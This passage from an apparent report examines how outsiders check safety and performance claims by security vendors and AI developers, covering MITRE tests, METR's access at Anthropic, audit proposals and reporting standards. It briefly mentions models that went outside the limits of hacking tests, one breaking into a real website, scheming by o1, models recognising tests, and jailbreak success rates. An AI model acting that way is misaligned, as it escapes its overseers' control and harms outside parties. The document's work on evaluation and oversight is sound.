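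Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the tests "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity rather than security. Three months later, CrowdStrike was advertising its perfect score. The company had skipped the 2024 round. According to a Reddit user who claimed to work there, that round was due to take place soon after a faulty CrowdStrike update caused a worldwide outage.

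ESET says many buyers treat the evaluation as a kind of certification, so vendors that stay out can lose large deals. Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks are well enough known that they may be able to absorb the losses, but a small vendor probably can't.

In February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council to support ATT&CK and the evaluations. On September 15 the British testing company SE Labs launched a rival evaluation, PIVOT, which follows each attack from start to finish and records how far the attacker got. Poireault reports that Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester, which advise technology buyers, will examine the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results in January 2027.

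SE Labs ran a private pilot before its public test. Cisco and Trend Micro took part in the pilot, but SE Labs doesn't name either as a participant in the public test. Its list may be incomplete, or the two vendors may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to their pilot results. But if vendors can see a private result before they commit to a public test, the public results will tend to be flattering, as with AI developers' private tests on Chatbot Arena.

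MITRE's evaluations are continuing. Field Effect, a smaller vendor, has announced that it is taking part in 2026.

### Special versions for testers

An outside test informs buyers only if the tester gets the same product they do. In *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, Chelmo (2026) writes that vendors often enter a version tuned for the test, which he calls "MITRE Mode". He alleges that in 2023 many of them added a leaked copy of MITRE's testing tool to their products' lists of known threats, but he doesn't name the vendors. Chelmo works for Exabeam, whose software uses data from these products.

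The evidence from antivirus software is firmer. In spring 2015 three testing labs, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, jointly announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had been sending them specially configured versions of its software. These versions turned on a detection engine, licensed from the antivirus company Bitdefender, that was off by default in the version most Qihoo users had. The labs said this default gave users considerably less protection. Days later they announced that products from Tencent, another Chinese company, contained changes that made them look faster in tests but did not benefit users. The labs withdrew the awards they had given both companies that year.

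The labs' original figures for Qihoo were accurate for the copies they had tested. The labs caught the switch only because they compared those copies with the ones the public could download. Chelmo's suggested remedy is to get an ordinary copy from a reseller, which researchers at the University of Piraeus in Greece have done.

### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

In 2016, CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, to test its Falcon product privately, but ended the arrangement because it thought the tests were poor. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that the tests had flagged legitimate programs, such as Skype, as malicious. NSS Labs bought Falcon from a reseller, continued testing it for a public report, and ended up in court.

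In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, alleging that it had obtained the Falcon software illegally and hadn't finished the tests. CrowdStrike asked a federal judge to block the report, but the judge refused. NSS Labs then published the report, which gave Falcon a "caution" rating, the lab's lowest.

The two companies reached a confidential settlement in May 2019. NSS Labs retracted the result and apologised, admitting that its testing was incomplete and that Falcon, a product meant to block attacks, "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". The settlement doesn't show how Falcon would have done in a fair test, and by then buyers had gone more than two years without a correction from NSS Labs.

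The case shows that outsiders' figures can be wrong too, and that they need the same checks on test conditions as a vendor's. It also shows that testing a company's product without its cooperation can be expensive. A tester with less money might have dropped the report when sued, even if its results were right.

### Contracts that ban publishing results

Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's permission. Programmers call this restriction a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s he and his colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then banned its customers from publishing benchmarks, and other software companies did the same.

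A DeWitt clause prohibits customers from publishing their test results without the vendor's permission, though the vendor can still advertise its own. If the vendor approves only the results it likes, the rest stay hidden, like the antidepressant trials that were never published in a journal.

Clauses that ban publishing benchmarks have sometimes failed. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, had one that also covered reviews, and demanded a retraction when a magazine criticised its firewall. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court barred the company from using the clause because its wording was deceptive, but did not outlaw all such clauses. In August 2018 Intel put a ban on publishing benchmarks into the licence for a security update that was expected to slow some computers. It removed the ban within days, after programmers complained publicly.

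### The dispute over a testing standard

NSS Labs also complained about restrictive licences in September 2018, when it filed an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit whose members include both vendors and testers. NSS Labs alleged that the defendants had conspired to boycott it, that vendors' licences stopped it from legally buying products for public tests, and that AMTSO's new testing standard would help vendors avoid unwelcome results.

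The standard is voluntary and deals mainly with procedure. A tester that follows it has to:

- announce a public test in advance and publish a plan
- treat all the products equally and disclose any known imbalance in the design
- disclose who paid for the test and any conflicts of interest
- let vendors comment on the plan and dispute their results.

Vendors that formally take part also have to disclose conflicts of interest and anything else that could make the results unreliable. AMTSO checks whether the tester followed the procedure, but it doesn't certify that the results are correct.

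NSS Labs objected most to the advance notice, which it compared to giving vendors the answers before the test, according to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*. Notice gives a vendor time to prepare a special version, but the best argument for it is that NSS Labs might not have published its mistake with Falcon if it and the vendor had agreed on the settings first. A tester could get most of the benefits of both notice and secrecy by buying an ordinary copy of the product, keeping the attacks secret and letting the vendor check only the settings.

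A judge dismissed the antitrust claims in August 2019, partly because NSS Labs hadn't shown how the alleged boycott damaged the market. According to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that represented Symantec, NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October. It dropped the case on December 3, so no court decided whether there had been a boycott. NSS Labs (2019) said AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" over the previous year. An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit". NSS Labs closed in 2020.

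### When outside tests helped buyers

MITRE's early evaluation rounds gave buyers little information about false alarms, which take up staff time. Kaspersky pointed out that in one round the attack was the only activity on the test machines, so a product that flagged everything could have received full marks. In 2024 MITRE added harmless activity and counted the alerts it triggered. William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

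Publishing the detailed results also helped, but mostly after someone had interpreted them. Forrester says many security staff struggle to understand the data, partly because MITRE won't say which outcomes are better. Forrester's analysts used the 2024 results to build a calculator, described in *Go Beyond the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation*, that estimates what it would cost to detect the attacks with each product. MITRE could do some of this interpretation itself without naming a winner. If it published the same few numbers for every vendor, such as first-run detections, detections after changes, alerts and false alarms, it would be easier to catch a company that advertised only one of them.

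Buyers also need to see the bad results. In 2015, the labs publicly named the companies that had sent them special versions of their products and revoked those companies' awards. NSS Labs, by contrast, removed the names of vendors with low scores and "caution" ratings from its 2019 group test results. Its chief executive called this "promote, not demote". Customers could still see which products had done well, but not whether a product they already owned had failed or hadn't been included.

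## Getting an AI developer's figure tested by someone else

Suppose a developer reports that its model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests. An outsider who wants to check this needs the exact version of the model, the prompts (or a description good enough to write an equivalent set) and the grader's instructions. They also need to know which safeguards were on and be able to test with the same ones.

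Outside testers also need enough attempts. If a developer reports a 1% rate of harmful answers and the true rate is 2%, an outsider who sends 100 prompts has about a 40% chance of seeing one harmful answer or none, and so having no reason to doubt the developer. For an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 1%, they need roughly 800 prompts. If the figure is instead the share of tasks on which an attack succeeds within 100 attempts, testing 800 tasks could take up to 80,000 attempts. Developers suspend accounts that keep sending dangerous requests, so an ordinary customer account may not last that long.

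The last two requirements are time and freedom to publish. A tester who gets the model three days before launch can run only quick tests. If the tester needs the developer's permission to publish and no results appear, readers can't tell whether nobody ran a test or the developer disliked the result.

### Rerunning, retesting and auditing

An outsider can rerun the developer's test with the same prompts and grader. This catches arithmetic mistakes, lucky runs and results from the wrong version of the model, but it repeats every flaw in the design. Someone who reran OpenAI's 2025 mental health test perfectly would again find that failures fell by about 89%, but still only on cases that earlier models had handled badly.

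Testing the same claim with new prompts or a new grader can expose such flaws. The claim is much stronger if the two results agree. If they disagree, the developer can say, perhaps correctly, that the outsider's test was unfair.

An outsider can also audit the developer's records by reading its plans, logs and internal results and questioning its staff. Only an audit is likely to find runs that the developer abandoned or results it never published. OpenAI used a limited form of audit for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the most harm a criminal could do with it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. It changed the procedure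 in response, and published which suggestions it adopted and why it rejected others.

METR has audited Anthropic's reasoning in a similar way. For a review in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR considered weak evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Rerunning the survey would not have revealed this, because the problem was what Anthropic inferred from it.

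### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a commercial prediction model comes from medicine. Epic, which makes the medical-records software that many American hospitals use, supplied them with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly unless doctors treat it early. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone outside the company had published a test of it.

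Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

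They also calculated that, with an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. It would still have missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so a doctor would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

Part of the gap may come from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores the model gave before sepsis began, since a later warning is of little use. When they included scores from up to three hours after onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, which is within Epic's range. This doesn't prove that Epic counted late scores, but the model could have done well partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection, because its inputs included whether doctors had ordered antibiotics.

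Epic objected that the researchers hadn't first tuned the model to the hospital, as it expects customers to do. That is a fair objection to one hospital's result, but if the model needs tuning to reach 0.76, Epic should have said so next to the figure. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed the model's definition of sepsis, made it less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

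The Michigan researchers had an advantage that chatbot testers usually lack, because the model was already running in their hospital and they had records of every patient's outcome. Outsiders can buy access to ChatGPT or Claude, but only the developer can see how the model behaves across all its actual use.

### Government institutes and rival companies

The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before release and has the expertise to design its own tests. Readers often see its results first in the developer's system card, as they did with the sabotage test on Mythos 5, so the developer decides how prominent to make them.

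The American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a Commerce Department division that is supposed to be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff now also report informally to a White House office. Political pressure could make a government tester too lenient with a company the administration favours or too harsh on one it dislikes, and a reader could not easily detect either bias.

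Competitors have the skill and computing power to test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the outer safeguards switched off. The results, published that August, included criticism that each company would probably have left out of its own launch posts. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and reported that they often declined to answer factual questions.

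The exchange had limits as a check on safety figures. Each company used tests it had developed mainly on its own models, so the tests may suit those models better. By the time they published, both had released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A company may also want to embarrass a competitor, or may hold back if the competitor is about to publish a report on it.

Commercial disputes can also affect access. In early August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but it was free to refuse.

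### What OpenAI's testers agree to

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and one extract requires them to submit any research publication to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extracts do not limit the grounds on which it can refuse approval. Several critical reports have still been published through this process, including Apollo Research's report on scheming by o1.

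The definition of confidential information is broad, and includes the outputs of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, along with whatever the tester produced by using that version. Testers often work on an early version, and if OpenAI then releases a slightly different one, the results from the early version could stay confidential even though the product is on sale. Another, more generous extract lets researchers publish results from a generally available version without approval, and ends confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret. The two extracts use different names for the parties, so they probably come from different contracts, and a reader of a particular report won't know which terms applied.

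OpenAI gives some testers the technical access they need. For GPT-5, testers working on biology and hacking got the model both with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and it says payment never depends on the results.

### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said some of the relevant information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it would show that information to evaluators, who would then give the public their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

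EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Under the terms it describes, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories.

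Two METR reports from November 5 show how much the power to redact can matter. METR dates the underlying work from August to October, so the reports may not reflect the new terms exactly. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from them, rather than only information in set categories. METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

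METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

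The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is a better example of what inside access can add. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Brinsa, a business consultant and commentator, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

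1.97 is less than 2, so the public sentence was consistent with that indicator. But a reader who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could have thought the factor was 1.2 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders couldn't have made this correction by testing the public models, because the figure measures how quickly Anthropic's staff work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

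Other evaluators may get less freedom. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who say both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies worried that trade secrets might leak to rivals. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, according to Radar Digital's summary of the Reuters story, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

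### Which model answered?

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that outsiders who tried to measure Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had trouble knowing which model they were testing. Anthropic's filters screened every prompt for subjects such as hacking, biology and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts instead of Fable 5. The apps recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal instead, and could choose whether to retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

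The testers therefore had to decide what to count. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, published its results both ways:

| Vals AI's score for Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 answers refused prompts | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place |

The overall score hardly changed, but the science score fell sharply. If Fable 5 was about 93% accurate on the science questions it answered, it must have refused about 40% of the science questions.

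Agents' Last Exam, a test of long office-style and technical tasks, reports the two models' work separately. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. When tasks that Opus 4.8 completed wholly or partly were included, the pass rate was 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A third group, the ARC Prize Foundation, didn't run its verified tests because Anthropic required every user to let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation would not share its secret questions on those terms.

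These were tests of ability, but switching can distort safety figures in the same way. Suppose an outsider sends 1,000 dangerous prompts to a product like this. The filter diverts 900 to the older model, which gives four harmful answers, and the other 100 reach the new model, which gives six. A customer needs the product's overall failure rate, which is 1%. Someone who wants to know what happens when the filter misses a prompt needs the new model's failure rate on the 100 prompts that got through, which is 6%, but a tester who can't see which model answered can report only the 1%.

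Testing with the filters off would not have shown what customers were getting, because the public couldn't use that version. Anthropic could also retune the filters at any time, so a second tester might get a different result from the same prompts a month later. A developer could solve most of these problems by labelling each answer with the model that wrote it, giving the filters version numbers, and agreeing not to keep approved testers' prompts.

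### A proposal for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system to replace these private arrangements. It defines a frontier AI audit as a third party's rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. They would also choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's.

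Because some audits can establish more than others, the proposal grades them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues call for research to make such audits possible.

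METR's position inside Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although METR still depends on Anthropic for access and for permission to publish details. Publishing the level would help readers of a safety figure, because "independently assessed" can currently mean anything from a week of access to a chatbot to three months inside the company.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings to lapse when those conditions change. Silent switching between models or a retuned filter, for example, should trigger a new check.

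Several of the proposal's dozens of contributors come from organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would probably carry out the audits, so these contributors have an interest in demand for audits. Contributors don't necessarily endorse every part of the proposal. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. The two approaches suit different claims, because an auditor can check a figure such as "0.1% of attacks succeed" against the company's logs but has little to check in a statement that overall risk is low.

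### Cost, security and independence

Good tests of AI agents are expensive. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, warned that testing the model alone can miss the effect of that software, EconoTimes reports. If one attempt at a long task costs $1, the 80,000 attempts in the earlier example would cost $80,000 for a single figure. Many academics can't afford that, but it is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. Developers could reduce the cost for everyone by releasing their test software and letting approved testers run it for free.

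Security is a more serious objection, because testers may hold unreleased models, dangerous prompts and secrets from several companies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses. The models also pose a risk. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone outside the intended limits of hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Irregular, a security firm. In Irregular's case, the model broke into a real website because the firm had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

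These incidents are a good reason to limit who tests dangerous abilities and where, but a weaker argument for leaving the tests to developers, since Anthropic has found security incidents in its own test runs. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Many safety figures need no such precautions. For example, anyone with an ordinary account could check how often a model flatters its users.

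Testers also depend on the companies they test. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free access and computing credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a check on it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. SE Gyges points out that a financial auditor with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk.

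METR publicly disagreed with both the February and August risk reports, which is evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. But it seems to have kept its access both times, so nobody knows what it would do if disagreeing put that access at risk. I find SE Gyges more persuasive on authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but unlike a bank, which can't remove its examiners, Anthropic could end METR's access.

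Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Auditors should disclose their financial relationships with the companies.
- Standard contracts should stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor.
- People who move between a developer and an auditor should have to wait before working on the other side.
- A separate body should inspect the auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation, much as America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the firms that audit listed companies.

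The last of these would matter most, because a developer that disliked an auditor's findings could not then replace the auditor with an unqualified one. Auditors would also need to be paid in a way that doesn't let the developer choose them, such as through a fee that all developers pay into a common fund.

A developer can turn even an honest audit into advertising by quoting it, as security vendors did with MITRE's results. For example, Anthropic could truthfully announce that METR agreed the catastrophic risks from its models were low, but leave out METR's view that those models might have crossed the early-warning threshold. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and the full sentence is on METR's website. An auditor could guard against selective quotation by writing a two-sentence summary of its findings that names the versions covered, and requiring the developer to print the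 whole summary wherever it uses the auditor's name. METR's verdict applied to models that existed on July 15, so Anthropic couldn't fairly use it to promote Fable 5.2, which was released in November.

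## Writing a safety figure that others can check

A developer can save outsiders much of this work by publishing the details of a test next to its result. Researchers have proposed several standards that list the details a reader needs. One of the most thorough standards is for tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

### The 28 criteria of STREAM

Researchers from METR, SecureBio, the policy institute GovAI and elsewhere published *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

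- Threat relevance (3 criteria). The developer describes the kind of attacker and weapon it is worried about, states which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and prints a sample question and answer. It can black out the dangerous parts.
- Test construction and grading (9). The developer gives the number of questions, the format of the answers and the source of the answer key. If people graded the answers, it describes their qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed. If an AI did, it names the model, describes its instructions and says whether anyone compared its grades with an expert's.
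- Elicitation (3), meaning the effort to draw out everything the model can do. The developer names the exact version, lists the safeguards that were on, and describes the prompts, tools and time limits.
- Performance (3). The developer reports a suitable summary, such as the average and highest scores, with a margin of error and the number of runs. It also gives results under other conditions.
- Baseline (5). The developer reports how human experts did on the same test, who they were and how long they had. If it has no such scores, it explains why and offers another comparison.
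- Interpretation (5). The developer states its conclusion and what evidence would have changed it. It also predicts how the model might improve over the next few months, and reports any notable disagreements and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for also meeting all or most of its other requirements. For example, a developer that used only part of a test gets half a point for giving the number of questions it used, and a full point if it also explains how it chose them. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the paper that introduced the test.

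One of STREAM's invented examples shows why readers need results under more than one condition. A model scores 47.3% on average in the standard setup, but 63.7% with extra supporting software, a higher resource limit and the best of five answers. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could publish an accurate figure by reporting only the 47.3%.

If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can earn the same credit by showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement about it.

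### How three developers' reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each report at least partly met.

| Developer and model | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
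| OpenAI, o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have improved their reports by copying one another. All three used a version of the same virology test. Only Google gave margins of error, but it left out the human experts' scores that the other two reported. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly met the criterion. No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, for example, or a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but didn't explain what combination of results would have changed its conclusion.

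Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests that the newer model was no more dangerous. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later ran both models on the version they recommend, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it had used but didn't mention that this choice could hide an improvement.

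When Reed and colleagues added the missing scores for human experts to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. (The comparison is unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they took the harder version.)

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, which the companies hadn't seen when they wrote their reports. The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies would probably have scored lower. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before publishing. The reports date from spring 2025, and the researchers have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

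### What a survey of 101,843 results found missing

A developer uses STREAM when writing a report. *Evaluation Cards*, which a large group of researchers published in June 2026, works on results that are already public. Its software collects them from leaderboards, testing tools and volunteers, and shows readers what each one lacks. (It is a different project from the short reporting template that Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, proposed seven months earlier.)

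A card identifies the exact part of the test that produced each score. For example, for the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the card shows that the figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in a subset called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Without that information, two people could correctly quote very different scores for "MATH".

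The card also shows whether someone else has enough information to rerun the test, how much documentation exists, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others for the same model. It lists the exact missing settings for researchers and gives other readers a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The researchers applied the format to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, and found large gaps:

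- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. The maximum length of an answer was missing in 95.6% of cases, and temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, in 93.9%.
- The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, or three items out of 28.
- Only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

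In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider tested a model on the same benchmark, developers recorded none of the basic settings, while outsiders recorded 16.6% of them on average. When more than one organisation reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Readers nearly always see only one score, so they can't tell whether another tester would dispute it.

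The survey may exaggerate the gaps. A developer might state the temperature in a footnote on page 80 of a system card, where the software would miss it. Developers were also the only source for just 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for tests of AI agents. But many of the safety figures in system cards come from private tests, which outsiders can't run.

### Weakening a claim whose evidence is secret

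In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, proposed rules for safety claims in papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rules would apply to claims that a powerful model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. They would cover a score only if the authors used it to argue for such a claim.

Authors would have to list every such claim in the paper. For each one, they would say what evidence a reader needs to judge it, which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it in a laboratory or in real use, which safeguards and other components were running, and what remains uncertain. They would also put each claim into one of three tiers:

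| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone. The authors release the prompts, code, grading instructions and exact model version. | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors. The public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy. | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the developer | Background only |

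Authors could still mention a restricted claim, but they couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim. If a developer withholds a crucial detail from everyone, it loses a point under STREAM, but under the Oxford proposal it also has to change its conclusion.

The proposal includes an invented paper about a model called Frontier-7B, with one claim in each tier. The public claim is that training raised the share of harmful prompts the model refuses from 71% to 94%. The controlled claim is that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel finds this adequately supported, but notes that the AI grader disagreed with human experts on about 8% of a sample of 200 answers, and that nobody had tested the model as an agent or checked whether it recognised that it was being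 tested. The restricted claim is that 90 days of monitoring showed no rise in incidents. This may interest readers, but it can't be used to justify releasing the model.

The confidential panel would initially review at most five papers a year. The proposal covers conference papers, not system cards. But the rule about weakening claims doesn't depend on NeurIPS, so any developer could follow it, and readers can apply it to a claim whose author hasn't.

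### Rewriting "up to 99%"

Most of the detailed guidance doesn't cover claims about blocking attacks. STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks for now, though its designers think it would be easy to extend. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science represents nine countries and the EU, and its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out tests of safeguards. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, in January 2026, is also about benchmarks. The closest general list is *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's innovation department (ISED), which asks evaluators to report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest.

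A developer can still combine these standards. In an invented example, a company advertises that "our safeguards block up to 99% of attacks". It had tested 500 requests for prohibited hacking help, 100 in each of five categories, using one publicly known jailbreak on each. It could rewrite the claim in nine steps.

1. Replace the maximum with the overall result. The safeguards blocked 99% of attacks in the best category and 90% in the worst. Across all five they blocked 480 of 500, or 96%.
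2. Define a failure. The company's AI grader had passed any answer that opened with a refusal, even if instructions followed. The company now counts an attack as successful if the answer contains instructions that would help someone carry out the task. Two security specialists reread the answers and find 15 more successes, which brings the blocking rate down to 93%.
3. Describe the sample. The company had drawn the 500 tasks at random, 100 per category, from 2,000 that outside specialists wrote without seeing the safeguards.
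4. State how many attempts the attackers had and what they knew. The 93% is for a single attempt with an old attack. The company hires experienced testers, explains how the safeguards work and allows up to 100 attempts per task. They succeed on 110 of the 500 tasks, or 22%.
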